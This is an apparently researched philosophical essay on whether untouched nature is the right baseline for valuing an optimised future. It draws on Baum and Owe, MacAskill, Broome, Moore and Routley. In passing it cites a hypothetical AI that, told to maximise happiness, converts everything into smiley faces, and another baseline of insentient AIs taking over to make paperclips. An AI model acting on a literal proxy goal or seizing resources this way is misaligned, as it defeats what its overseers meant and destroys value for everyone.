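# Whether untouched nature is the standard by which an optimised future should be judged

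## The two kinds of future being compared

People, or whatever succeeds them, may one day be able to rearrange far more than the surface of one planet. A small philosophical literature asks what they should then do with the rest of the universe. Some writers want to improve it, while others see worth in leaving stars, planets and living things to their own course. Both positions raise the question of whether a universe remade for the better should be judged against the one that would have existed if nobody had arranged it. Hardly anyone has written on that question directly. Most of the relevant arguments come from value theory, environmental ethics and the ethics of space exploration, and they usually concern something smaller, such as a forest or Mars.

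Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, isolate the choice by imagining a "cosmic genie". Humans find a genie that will grant exactly one wish. It can do anything to the part of the universe it can reach, as fast and for as long as the laws of physics allow. It can make dead worlds habitable, or take planets apart and rebuild them as swarms of machinery around their stars. It has no moral reasoning of its own, so it can carry out the wish "maximize expected utility" but not "do whatever is good or right". The wisher therefore has to spell out the standard, and the genie has no reason to spare anything the standard leaves out.

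The genie stands in for technology. Baum and Owe think advanced AI and nanotechnology might come close to its powers, possibly in the not too distant future. Their own answer is to preserve Earth and optimise the rest of the universe. They cite estimates of a hundred billion to a trillion stars in the Milky Way and a similar number of galaxies, though only some of that is within reach.

### Arranging matter to be good

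Baum and Owe call what the genie does "radical optimization", which means altering a thing in an extreme way so that it does as well as possible by some criterion. The thing can be a rock, the rings of Saturn or the whole accessible cosmos. One of their examples is a planet rebuilt as a giant mind that processes information and enjoys itself. The criterion can be a single value, such as happiness, or several values combined by some rule, such as happiness and biodiversity. In an optimised future, matter has been altered in this way on a large scale.

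An optimised future will almost automatically beat an untouched one on the criterion it was optimised for. The comparison with nature becomes interesting only when somebody doubts that criterion, or suspects that optimising destroys something the criterion leaves out. The exception is if the cosmos is best left unaltered. In that case, as Baum and Owe note, it is already in its optimal form, and the right wish is for the genie to do nothing.

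For many criteria, though, the best thing to wish for is repetitive. Suppose that each way of arranging a kilogram of matter has a fixed value, and that the value of the whole is the sum. If the best arrangement is worth *v* per kilogram, then *R* kilograms can be worth at most *Rv*, and the only way to reach *Rv* is to make only that arrangement or others exactly as good. Filling space with copies of whatever scores best is called tiling.

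Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft in which the philosopher William MacAskill sets out an idea developed with Christian Tarsney, shows that this result does not depend on simple addition. MacAskill describes two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill expects most people to think Variety is better. But suppose every life in Variety were raised to the level of the best one. The Pareto principle says that a world is better than another if the same individuals exist in both, nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, so the improved world is better than Variety. It also has the same number of lives at each level of welfare as Homogeneity, and a second principle, Anonymity, ranks any two such worlds as equally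 good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety according to any theory that satisfies both principles, as almost all prominent theories of how to rank populations do.

No one has ever faced that choice, because attempts to impose uniformity have tended to make people worse off as well as more alike. MacAskill takes the problem seriously because a future civilisation could search through possible digital minds for the most efficient design and then copy it perfectly.

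An obvious fix doesn't work very well either. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses an optimiser that, left to itself, would find the most easily emulated human life and run it everywhere. If it is told that identical lives have no independent value, it will probably turn to small, easily emulated variations on one life. To prevent that, the instruction must also cover similar lives, and someone must decide how similar is too similar. The paper raises the question of whether one worker ant's life differs significantly from another's, and the same question could arise about human lives once there are enough of them.

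In this report, an optimised future is one optimised for value. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who works on reducing suffering, uses nearly the same phrase for something else. In Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, an optimised future is one in which technology has reached its practical limits in domains such as computing power, data storage and speed of travel. Vinding thinks many different civilisations would end up there, since almost any goal is easier to reach with better tools, but sees no similarly strong tendency for them to arrive at one "optimized" set of values. A civilisation could have perfect computers and use them for war or for trivial ends. Reaching the limits of technology therefore makes large-scale optimisation for value possible without making it likely.

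### What nobody arranged

The other side of the comparison, nature, also needs a definition because the word is ambiguous. Everything consists of matter and obeys physical law, so in one sense a microchip is as natural as a fern. Baum and Owe set that sense aside and count processes as natural when technological civilisation has not altered them. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) follows ordinary usage, in which animals, plants, ecosystems and planets are natural, while machines, buildings, cities and artworks are not. It acknowledges that the line is blurry and that people have altered a great deal of what passes for natural on Earth.

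An optimised future is one that some agent has arranged to be valuable, while unoptimised nature is whatever exists, or would exist, without such arrangement. Unoptimised nature includes rainforests and tapeworms, but the moons of Saturn and the gas between galaxies make up a vastly larger share of it. The definition covers what would exist because nature changes even when no one interferes, as when stars burn out and species die off. An optimised future therefore has to be compared with the whole course of events in an untouched universe, not just with the universe as it is now.

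Neither interstellar gas nor living things were designed for the best, though living things can look as if they were. Evolution by natural selection shapes them, and in a loose sense it optimises them. Organisms vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and the heritable traits of those variants become common. Whether a trait is good for the organism, or good in any other way, matters only so far as it affects the number of descendants. Baum and Owe call humans "an artifact of evolution, not a product of moral optimization". If humans have been optimised for anything, it is reproductive success within their rather broad ecological niche.

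Trees in a forest are tall largely because their neighbours are tall. Each one puts years of growth into a trunk to avoid being shaded. If they could all have stayed short, they would have shared much the same sunlight with far less growth. The canopy that visitors admire results from this competition. Selection has shaped every tree, but nothing has arranged the forest to be beautiful, rich in species or pleasant to live in.

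Evolution can produce value without aiming at it, so its products need not be poor, and the forest may be magnificent. But its long survival doesn't show that it is close to the best possible, because a process that selects for one thing is very unlikely to maximise another. Baum and Owe think it plausible, perhaps very likely, that human beings fall short of the best arrangement of their matter by a variety of moral standards, and the same reasoning applies to forests and coral reefs.

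### Words for value

Some things have only instrumental value, which means they are worth having only for what they lead to. A river, for example, has instrumental value to the town that drinks from it. A series of things, each valued for leading to the next, has to end somewhere, and the value of the thing at the end is traditionally called intrinsic value. Zimmerman and Bradley (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, introduce it as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", following the custom of treating the two phrases as equivalent.

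Intrinsic value and final value may not be equivalent, and for nature the difference is large. Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that philosophers had conflated two questions, whether we value a thing as an end or as a means, and whether its value comes from the thing itself or from something outside it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen take up the split in *A Distinction in Value* (1999). Intrinsic value, in the strict sense, depends only on a thing's internal properties, while final value is value for its own sake, whatever it depends on. Pleasure is the usual example of intrinsic value, since its goodness seems to lie in how it feels. A letter in a dead parent's handwriting may have final value without having much intrinsic value. Even if a forgery matched it molecule for molecule, its owner would still want the original for its own sake.

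Wilderness could easily be like the letter. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions that some philosophers find intrinsic value in "wildernesses untouched by human hand". Being untouched is a fact about a place's history, so even an exact replica made by the genie would lack it. If that fact is what makes the place valuable, then its value is final rather than intrinsic in the strict sense. Much environmental writing, including the survey by Owe and colleagues, uses "intrinsic" for what is strictly called "final" value, so the word alone doesn't show which claim a writer is making.

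Bramble's *Welfarism* describes welfarism as the view that facts about individuals' well-being fully determine which of two possible worlds is better. Pure welfarists consider only how well or badly off everyone is. For them, a painting sealed in a vault that nobody will ever open adds no value to the world. Impure welfarists also count other facts about well-being, such as who deserves it, how evenly it is spread or what kinds of pleasure people feel. Much of welfarism's appeal comes from the thought that nothing would matter without sentient beings, which leaves little room for a lifeless moon to have value.

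Bramble also describes a narrow version of welfarism, on which one world can be better than another only if some individual exists in both. A remade universe and an untouched one might have no inhabitants in common. They would then be incomparable on this view, and a narrow welfarist would have little advice for the genie's owner. A wide welfarist can still compare them by asking how well off the inhabitants of each are, whoever they are.

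Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to the others. For example, a pluralist might think that happiness and the survival of species are both good, and that neither is good merely because of the other. Pluralists need not oppose optimisation, because Baum and Owe's definition lets the criterion combine several values, provided that somebody can say how to combine them.

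### Five cases

Five imagined universes make the comparison concrete.

1. The lifeless cosmos has galaxies, stars and planets, and no life anywhere at any time.
2. The living planet is one world like Earth before humans, left alone in an otherwise lifeless cosmos. It has forests and animals, with whatever enjoyment and suffering the animals have, and no technological civilisation ever appears.
3. In the happiness-tiled cosmos, every reachable piece of matter supports copies of the happiest possible experience. Writers on the long-run future call such matter "hedonium".
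4. The smiley-face cosmos is just as uniform and contains no experience at all. Baum and Owe take the example from the literature on AI failures: humans tell an AI to maximise happiness, and it converts everything within reach into smiley faces. They suggest that the result may have no moral value.
5. The varied civilisation is MacAskill's Variety with its products added. Vast numbers of very different people lead excellent lives, and they fill their part of the universe with art, science, cities and gardens.

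The third case repeats a single experience rather than a whole life because of a problem a reader raised in a comment on the newsletter version of Forethought's *The Saturation View*. Copies of one person's entire life would have to include friendships with people who don't exist, so every copy would live in a delusion. On many accounts of well-being that makes the lives worse, and people might dislike the tiled world for that reason alone. Repeating a moment of bliss can avoid this problem, since the moment need not involve any friends.

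Scale can also mislead. The third, fourth and fifth cases use all the matter within reach, while the second has life on only one planet. Anyone who prefers the varied civilisation to the living planet may just be responding to its size. A fairer test would compare that civilisation with a universe containing a great many wild planets.

A pure, wide welfarist who adds up well-being can rank most of these futures. The happiness-tiled cosmos comes first and the varied civilisation second. The living planet's place depends on whether its animals' lives are good on balance. The lifeless cosmos and the smiley-face cosmos tie at zero, because neither contains anyone who is well or badly off. Baum and Owe call the smiley-face outcome a catastrophic loss, but they are comparing it with the present universe, which contains humans and other Earth life. Compared with a universe of barren rock and burning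 stars, it involves no loss of welfare. Anyone who thinks the lifeless cosmos is better needs a value other than welfare to explain why.

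## Five things "default standard" could mean

Calling untouched nature the default standard for an optimised future could mean any of five claims. They are easy to confuse because they sound alike, but they need different kinds of support, and one needs almost none.

The weakest claim is that untouched nature is the zero point on a scale of value, so better futures have positive values and worse ones have negative values. Unless goodness has a zero of its own, anyone can make this claim true by adopting that scale, much as the Celsius scale sets zero at the freezing point of water.

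Nature could instead be the comparison case, meaning what would exist if nobody optimised. Whether it is depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose the owner of Baum and Owe's genie can only make a wish or send the genie away, and sending it away would leave the stars and forests untouched. Then nature is the comparison case, however good or bad it is.

As a minimum standard, nature would mark the level below which an optimised future counts as a failure. This claim needs an argument about value to explain why failure starts there and not higher up. The obvious explanation is that people who rearrange a galaxy into something worse have wasted their time, but this works only if they could have kept the original galaxy.

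A presumption in nature's favour is a decision rule to leave wild things alone unless someone shows good reason to change them. People usually defend it by citing our ignorance and the difficulty of undoing mistakes. Criminal courts presume that defendants are innocent without believing that most of them are, and a cautious civilisation could likewise leave a planet alone while suspecting that it could improve it.

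The most ambitious claim is that nature is a model of a good world. It is true if wild nature has the features that make a world good, so that anyone designing a world from scratch should copy them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) come close to describing this view in *No Easy Eutopia*. They say that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as "an eternal nature preserve". An environmentalist may want the preserve because they think a good cosmos is a wild one. Someone focused on suffering may only think that settlers would bring more suffering, and might be just as content with a preserve that had nothing alive in it.

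Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe an appealing future they call common-sense utopia. It has a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time, and Earth is "an untrammelled natural paradise" in which nonhuman animals suffer very little. Wild nature on Earth has never been like that. Anyone who likes this picture is using an altered version of nature as the model, and must be relying on some other standard to decide what to alter.

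### Why the claims come apart

Suppose nearly everything in wild nature that can feel is in pain nearly all the time, and the only alternative to optimising is to leave it that way. Nature is then the comparison case, but it would make a terrible model. It would also be far too lenient as a minimum standard, because a future only slightly less horrible would pass. A presumption in its favour would be hard to defend, since every delay in optimising would prolong the misery. The zero of the scale could be set at nature's level or anywhere else.

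Suppose that an ordinary civilisation would have paved over this wretched planet anyway. Untouched nature can still be the zero point on the scale, but it is not what would have existed without optimisation.

The other three claims are just as independent. Someone can take nature as a model and still think the actual cosmos, with its one known living planet, is a poor example of it. That person might want the genie to plant forests on a billion dead worlds, which goes against any presumption in favour of leaving things alone, and might count a future no better than the present cosmos as a failure. Someone else can use nature as a minimum standard while thinking that the best worlds consist of cities and concert halls and that anyone who wants to leave a planet idle should have to justify it. A third person might hold that presumption in favour of leaving things alone only because they doubt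 their own competence. They can think nature mediocre and, once good evidence has overcome the presumption, judge the result against something much better. None of these three positions commits anyone to a view on where the zero goes or what would happen if nobody optimised.

A general presumption in favour of whatever exists now protects Earth's motorways and car parks as well as its wild places, so singling out the wild places requires a further reason.

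### What would exist if nobody optimised

The comparison case is closest to ordinary talk about what is good. As the philosopher John Broome points out in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993), people often call a thing good when they mean that it is better than some obvious standard. For an action or event, that standard is usually what would have happened without it. Someone who says it's a good thing a friend brought the corkscrew means that forgetting it would have been worse. In the same way, someone could say "it is good that they optimised the galaxy" without any theory of nature's worth, meaning that things would otherwise have been worse.

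But untouched nature may not be what would otherwise have happened. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists what the universe might contain if humans never expanded into space, including stars being born and dying, the wild animals of Earth, alien civilisations, and any human-like society that might eventually evolve from those animals. A supplement to MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), written with the economist Philip Trammell, roughly estimates that if *Homo sapiens* alone died out, other life on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

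Even a civilisation that decides against optimising is still a civilisation. It will presumably mine asteroids and build on Mars for ordinary reasons.

A similar difficulty comes up in Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), a report from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. How bad extinction would be depends on what would have happened without it, and Mogensen borrows a way of answering that from Jeff McMahan's work on death. If a bus kills a young woman as she steps off the kerb, it would be perverse to measure her loss by imagining that the bus hit her a little less hard and she died of her injuries a few weeks later. McMahan proposes removing the cause of death completely while keeping as much as possible of her life up to then. Mogensen does not apply this to optimisation, where the result is awkward. Removing the decision to optimise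 while keeping the rest of history leaves a powerful civilisation in place, so one has to remove the civilisation as well to get back to untouched nature.

Philosophers have asked whether it is terrible to die at 82, and have argued about what to compare it with. Broome thinks the question is almost empty once everyone agrees that dying at 82 is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81. Similarly, an optimised future might be better than untouched nature, worse than a well-run ordinary civilisation and far better than an alien empire. Once we know this, we learn little more by asking which comparison is the default.

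The choice does affect calculations, however. MacAskill and Trammell define the value of the future as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Ignoring aliens, let *f* be the expected value of the future and *f\** the value of a best feasible one. Suppose aliens would otherwise have used a fraction *A* of the same resources, and used them as well as humans can be expected to. If the two civilisations evenly split the resources that each would have used without the other, humans displace alien activity worth *fA*/2. That amount must be subtracted from both figures, so the future is expected to achieve (*f* − *fA*/2)/(*f\** − *fA*/2) of what it could. With *f* at 10, *f\** at 100 and *A* at one half, the share falls from 10% to about 7.7%, even though human plans are the same, because the zero point is higher.

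On this definition, an AI that displaced aliens and built worthless structures would have a value well below zero. This is inconvenient for the comparison MacAskill and Trammell want to make, so they suggest a different baseline for it, in which insentient AIs take over, spread and make something like paperclips. They choose the baseline to suit the question, and it would be reasonable to use nature as a baseline in the same way.

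### Whether goodness has a zero

If one outcome really were worth zero, the claim that untouched nature is the zero point would be true or false in the way that claims about width are. Broome notes that "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower than an electron. Width has an absolute zero, which comparisons alone don't capture.

Broome looks for an equivalent in the value of lives. An obvious candidate is a life with none of the things that make a life go well or badly, such as that of a person who is never conscious. This life contains zero wellbeing, but it still makes sense to ask whether it would have been better if it had never been lived, and someone could plausibly answer yes. If so, the life was bad despite having zero wellbeing. Broome concludes that goodness, unlike wellbeing, has no natural zero. Any claim about what is good can be stated as a claim about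 what is better than what.

The argument is about lives, but it also applies to the lifeless cosmos. That cosmos contains no wellbeing, so a pure welfarist will give it a zero. Whether it is better than nothing is still an open question, and people who value stars for their own sake will say that it is. The welfarist can't refute them by appealing to the definition of wellbeing. A defender of nature can't insist that wild nature is the true zero either. If Broome is right, the welfarist and the defender of nature are both choosing where to set zero.

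Broome's main opponent is Derek Parfit, who thought that causing someone to exist can be good for that person without being better for them, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for that to be worse for. If he is right, goodness is not always a matter of being better than something else. But his claim is about what is good *for* people, so it doesn't set a zero point for the value of a universe with nobody in it. A universe full of torture may also seem bad in itself, not just worse than something else, but "worse than no universe at all" seems to cover most of what that means.

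### What moving the zero changes

Subtracting the same number *n* from every outcome's value *v*(*X*) moves the zero of the scale but never changes which outcome or which gamble is better. Every outcome's value falls by *n*, and so does the expected value of every gamble, because the probabilities add up to one. Ratios do change, because (*v*(*A*) − *n*)/(*v*(*B*) − *n*) depends on *n* for outcomes *A* and *B*. For example, the number of degrees doubles from 10°C to 20°C, but not from 50°F to 68°F, which are the same temperatures.

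Writers on the long-run future do use ratios, and Moorhouse and MacAskill define theirs. They consider only moral views that can rank all outcomes and gambles in line with the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Such a view determines the value of every outcome once numbers are assigned to any two outcomes of unequal value, which sets the zero and the unit of the scale. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, roughly one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

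The two writers define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor. If the gamble is lost, whales, rainforests and the rings of Saturn still exist, so the universe is not empty. Wild nature therefore sits at or near the bottom of the scale, and the scale does not show whatever value nature has. Neither writer argues that wild nature should be the standard.

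For example, suppose an empty universe is worth 0, wild nature is worth 20, some future F is worth 55 and the best future is worth 100.

| Outcome | Measured from emptiness | Measured from wild nature |
|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 | −20 |
| Wild nature | 20 | 0 |
| Future F | 55 | 35 |
| Best future | 100 | 80 |
| Best future divided by F | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The four outcomes rank in the same order in both columns, but the best future is over twice as good as F only when measured from nature. A 50–50 gamble between the best future and emptiness is worth 50 on the first scale, which is less than F. If losing means wild nature instead, the gamble is worth 60, which is more than F. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of a best feasible one. F achieves 55% measured from emptiness and about 44% measured from nature, so it qualifies on the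 first scale but not on the second. If nature were bad, at −20, F would achieve 62.5% measured from nature, and the best future would be only 1.6 times as good as F.

Both ratios are correct, because each describes a different gamble. But someone who reads "over twice as good" will misunderstand it if they assume the losing outcome is nothingness.

The difference will often be slight. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that civilisation could affect. If value rises in proportion to the resources used, the forests and animals of one planet are worth almost nothing compared with the best use of those galaxies, and subtracting their value hardly changes a ratio. The subtraction matters more if lifeless stars and planets have value too, because there are so many of them. It also matters when the future is small, such as a common-sense utopia confined to the solar system.

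### What extinction leaves behind

The 20 in the example is invented, and the true figure might be zero or negative. Mogensen asks whether humanity's survival is desirable, and counts every being that matters morally, human or not. Other sentient life could survive human extinction. Toby Ord attributes about a fifth of this century's total existential risk to engineered pandemics, and a pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, because pathogens spread less easily between genetically distant species.

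Mogensen also sets aside Schopenhauer's remark that it would have been better if the sun had produced as little life on the earth as on the moon. The worlds Mogensen compares share the actual past, including the origin of life. An empty universe can have a place on the scale, but nobody alive today could choose one.

Without people, there would probably be more wild animals, at least for some time. Mogensen cites average declines over forty years of 28% in land vertebrate numbers and 22% in marine vertebrate numbers. Many writers doubt that these animals' lives are good on balance, because wild animals suffer so much. But if their lives are slightly good, total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, ranks a planet full of them above an empty one. With enough animals, it might even rank that planet above a large and happy human civilisation. Mogensen compares this to Parfit's "repugnant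 conclusion", that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a population of excellent ones.

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed critical level from each life's welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 2, a million animals with a lifetime welfare of 1 each have a value of minus one million, compared with plus one million on the total view. So even though these animals' lives are worth living, nature is better than an empty world on the total view and worse on the critical-level view. Mogensen observes that if the critical level is high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, the world would probably be better without most of its animals.

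Mogensen also discusses a version of the total view that gives absolute priority to higher goods, so that no quantity of simple animal pleasure can match even a little of a higher good such as artistic creativity. If people alone have the higher goods, wild nature is slightly better than emptiness, and a decent human future is incomparably better than both. The single scale in the example can't represent this theory, because a gamble between the best future and emptiness would be better than a guaranteed wild planet, however small the chance of the best future.

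The comparison may also depend on the period it covers. Humans are reducing the number of wild animals now, but the brightening sun is likely to destroy the biosphere in roughly a billion years, and perhaps only technology could save it. So there might be more wild animals over all of time if humans survive than if they don't.

All these theories concern only welfare. Mogensen mentions that ecosystems and species might have value without having interests of their own. If they do, nature's place on the scale would change again.

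### Low scores and minimum standards

A scale that runs from extinction to the best feasible future makes most futures look poor. Moorhouse called this a "missing mood" when answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. A future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value needn't be hollow or neutral, even though it sounds that way. The present world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real. Moorhouse is right, because a future with a low positive score can be far below the best feasible one and still be better than extinction, and so better than whatever wild nature extinction would leave behind.

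The same problem affects minimum standards defined as a fraction of the best. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near zero if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and they use this to make the idea of existential catastrophe precise. Elsewhere in the same series, an illustration of a view on which value has no upper limit gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. Nobody in the series combines the two figures, but together they imply that being locked into a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people would be an existential catastrophe.

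A minimum set at the level of wild nature avoids that result, provided the utopia is better than nature, as most people would surely think it is. But this minimum can be too easy to meet. If nature is worth 20 and the best future is worth 100, a future worth 21 passes, even though it achieves only about 1% of the possible improvement over nature.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* raises a more general doubt about cut-offs by asking why people should care only about "drastic" losses of humanity's long-term potential, when less dramatic improvements might be worth more in expectation. The same doubt applies to a cut-off at nature's level. If nature is mediocre, most of the futures the genie's owner would seriously consider are well above it, and a minimum standard doesn't help rank them.

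## Whether nature has value when nobody is there

If untouched nature is worth nothing, any future with slightly more happiness than misery would meet a minimum standard set at nature's level. A stricter standard requires nature to have some value of its own. Nobody will ever see almost all of the universe, so how strict the standard is depends largely on whether nature can be good unobserved.

"Nobody" can mean no people, or no beings that can feel. A forest without people may still be full of animals. Sentientists, who hold that only beings capable of feeling matter morally, can say that such a forest is good because its animals live well, and pure welfarists can agree. Neither group can give a similar reason for valuing a forest of plants alone or the rings of Saturn. The best-known thought experiments about unobserved nature don't always distinguish these two meanings.

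### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick claimed that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. He granted that a person may pursue beauty without thinking of an audience, but he thought this reasonable only so far as beauty contributes to human happiness or excellence. G. E. Moore quotes the claim in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replies that he does think it rational.

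Moore asks the reader to imagine two worlds. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in such proportions that each adds to the beauty of the whole. The other is a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or recoil from the second. Moore holds that the beautiful world is still better, and that human enjoyment can't explain this because there isn't any. He concludes, against Sidgwick, that something besides the condition of human beings affects how good a world is.

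Sidgwick's claim was universal, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Moore can therefore admit that nobody will ever face this choice, that the beautiful world would be even better with people to admire it, and that other goods usually come first in practice.

Later in the book, Moore proposes a general test for intrinsic value, the method of isolation. *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) connects this test with the two worlds. To find out whether a thing has intrinsic value, one imagines it existing alone and asks whether its existence would be good. To compare two things, one considers each in isolation. The test excludes instrumental value, since a thing that exists alone is not useful for anything. It may also exclude final value that depends on a thing's relations. For example, the dead parent's letter would be just a marked sheet of paper if it were the only object in the universe.

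It is hard to imagine an unseen world without picturing how it would look to someone. A sunset, for example, is the way a sinking sun looks from somewhere on the ground. Moore fills the ugly world with whatever disgusts humans, but a heap of filth might suit a dung beetle. Readers who prefer the beautiful world may just be enjoying the picture in their minds. This weakens Moore's evidence, since most readers would probably prefer the beautiful world whether or not unseen beauty has any value. It doesn't refute him, because people can imagine an empty room without supposing that they are in it.

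Moore explicitly excludes only human observers, so a fairer test for a sentientist would remove all animals from both worlds. The two worlds would then resemble the lifeless cosmos and the smiley-face cosmos, which a pure welfarist ranks equally. Moore's reasoning would rank the lifeless cosmos higher if its stars and planets are more beautiful than an endless array of smiley faces.

Even then, the argument would not make nature the standard. Moore's beautiful world is a selection of Earth's best scenery in ideal proportions, not wild nature. He also says that if nothing better than beauty were attainable, people would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful. The genie could make most of the cosmos more beautiful. So if Moore is right, unseen nature has some value, and its owner has a reason to improve it.

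Moore later gave up this conclusion. As Lamb records, *Principia Ethica* itself describes the value of unseen beauty as negligible compared with that of consciousness of beauty. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. He may have been right the first time, but his change of mind makes it harder to treat the preference for the beautiful world as obvious.

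### The last man

In 1973 the New Zealand philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, described the last survivor of a collapsed civilisation. This man sets about killing every living thing he can, animal or plant, painlessly if you like. Routley's target was a principle of liberty that he placed at the core of Western ethics. It says that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. Lamb puts the argument in this form:

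1. If the principle is true, the last man may do what he does.
2. He may not do it.
3. So the principle is false.

The first premise holds if "others" means other people, or if painless killing does animals no harm. But the conclusion is only about what people may do. Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. The philosopher Val Routley, later Val Plumwood, raised it in print in 1975. By 1980 the two Routleys were using the case to argue against the view that things have value only if people use them, care about them or make them. To infer that the forest is valuable from the wrongness of the act, they need the further premise that the act is wrong because it destroys things that are valuable for their own sake.

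The act might instead be wrong because of what it reveals about the man. Someone who spends his last days wiping out life for no reason seems spiteful or callous, and people can show vices towards things of no value. A man who tortures a lifelike doll seems cruel even though the doll feels nothing. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth* objects that explaining the wrong by the man's bad character leaves out the value of nature itself. Many people probably feel that something is missing, but the objection assumes that nature has such value, which is what the case was meant to establish.

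Routley's second case gives the destroyers better motives. The last people are numerous, and radiation has made them unable to reproduce. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, farm all the arable land and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may be meeting reasonable needs, or keeping busy so that they don't brood on their extinction. Routley thinks they still behave badly. The motives matter, as Lamb notes in criticising a 1979 retelling by the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, in which the last generation acts out of bitterness. An article in The Conversation also brings back the vice that Routley had taken out, by having the survivors destroy nature out of resentment or despair.

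The verdict is less clear without the spite. People who clear forests to meet reasonable needs are doing what people have done for thousands of years, and some readers will see nothing wrong in it. But the last people could have good reasons and still be careless or greedy. Both of Routley's cases also involve killing animals. A sentientist can therefore condemn the last man for ending good lives, and would have no reason to concede anything unless the last man destroyed only moss and trees.

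Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, applied the idea to art. Benn thought that if all people were certain to die next Christmas Day, the destruction of some great works at the same moment would be a further cause for regret. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. If they do, the last man case doesn't give nature a special status, because the same reasoning would give value to paintings that nobody will see again.

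Robert Elliot offered a more traditional explanation in 1978. Preference utilitarians count it as good when a desire is fulfilled, even if the person who had it never finds out. If Routley wants stands of mountain ash to be growing in 2078, that is a reason to let them grow. Lamb objects that the forest's protection then depends on what people happen to want. Routley had already complained that a blue whale's survival shouldn't depend on what humans see on television.

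Don Mannison, another early critic, accepted the first premise but doubted the second. He asked what Routley could say to someone who didn't think the last man's act was wrong. He added that a survey showing that most people think it wrong would not prove them right.

### How people judge the last human

A survey can still show how common the reaction is and what tends to go with it. In *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings* (2022), Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco put a version of the case to 1,508 people in Singapore, using quotas for age, gender, race, income and region to match the population. In their story, a war kills every human except one. The survivor sets a device to destroy all living things 1,000 months later, then dies, and the device works.

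Lan and colleagues randomly assigned 741 people to a version in which humans had depended on nature until the war, and 767 to one in which they no longer did. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the act was morally wrong, and the averages were 5.37 and 5.39. Both were well above the midpoint of 4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants also rated statements about whether sentient organisms, non-sentient organisms and nature as a whole are valuable in themselves, and whether they felt a personal bond with each. Lan and colleagues then used each set of ratings separately to predict how wrong participants thought the act was. The table gives the Akaike information criterion for each prediction, a measure of fit; lower numbers are better.

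| What participants were rating | Valuable in itself | Personal bond |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient organisms | 4381 | 4782 |
| Non-sentient organisms | 4441 | 4774 |
| Nature as a whole | 4486 | 4719 |

Belief in the value of sentient organisms predicted the judgments best, as one would expect if many participants objected mainly to the death of the animals. Belief in the value of non-sentient organisms was the second-best predictor, but each prediction used only one set of ratings, so the results don't show whether valuing plants makes any difference among people who already value animals.

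Human concerns may also have influenced the answers. People who thought that humans fully depend on nature in real life tended to judge the act more harshly, and this link was about as strong among those who had read that humans no longer depended on it. They may have been judging the real world rather than the story, or people who care about nature may tend both to believe that humans depend on it and to judge the act harshly.

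Adventure Journal's *Does Nature Have Value Beyond What it Provides Humans?* reports that more than 82% of surveyed Ohio residents acknowledged the intrinsic value of wildlife. Someone who thinks only sentient beings matter morally could agree, since much wildlife can feel. A survey of what people think about nature that no one experiences would have to describe a planet with only plants and microbes, preferably one destroyed by an asteroid so that no one is to blame for the loss.

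### The distant planet

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses a thought experiment in which nobody does anything wrong. He imagines a planet on the far side of the galactic core that we will never see or interact with, and asks what we would hope for there, for the planet's own sake.

Schwitzgebel begins with a choice between a sterile rock and a planet with life. If life is better, he asks whether it should be only microbes, or reefs and rainforests with alien versions of bats, squid and ferns. He then asks whether some of the creatures should be able to talk, make art and wonder where the stars came from, and whether those creatures should all have the same values and ideas or different ones. At each step he hopes for the richer planet and expects his readers to do the same.

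The argument needs two premises. The first is that this planet will never affect us, so its value can't come from being useful to us. The second is that the planet would be better with rich life than without any. Together they imply that rich life is good for its own sake, or at least brings about something else that is.

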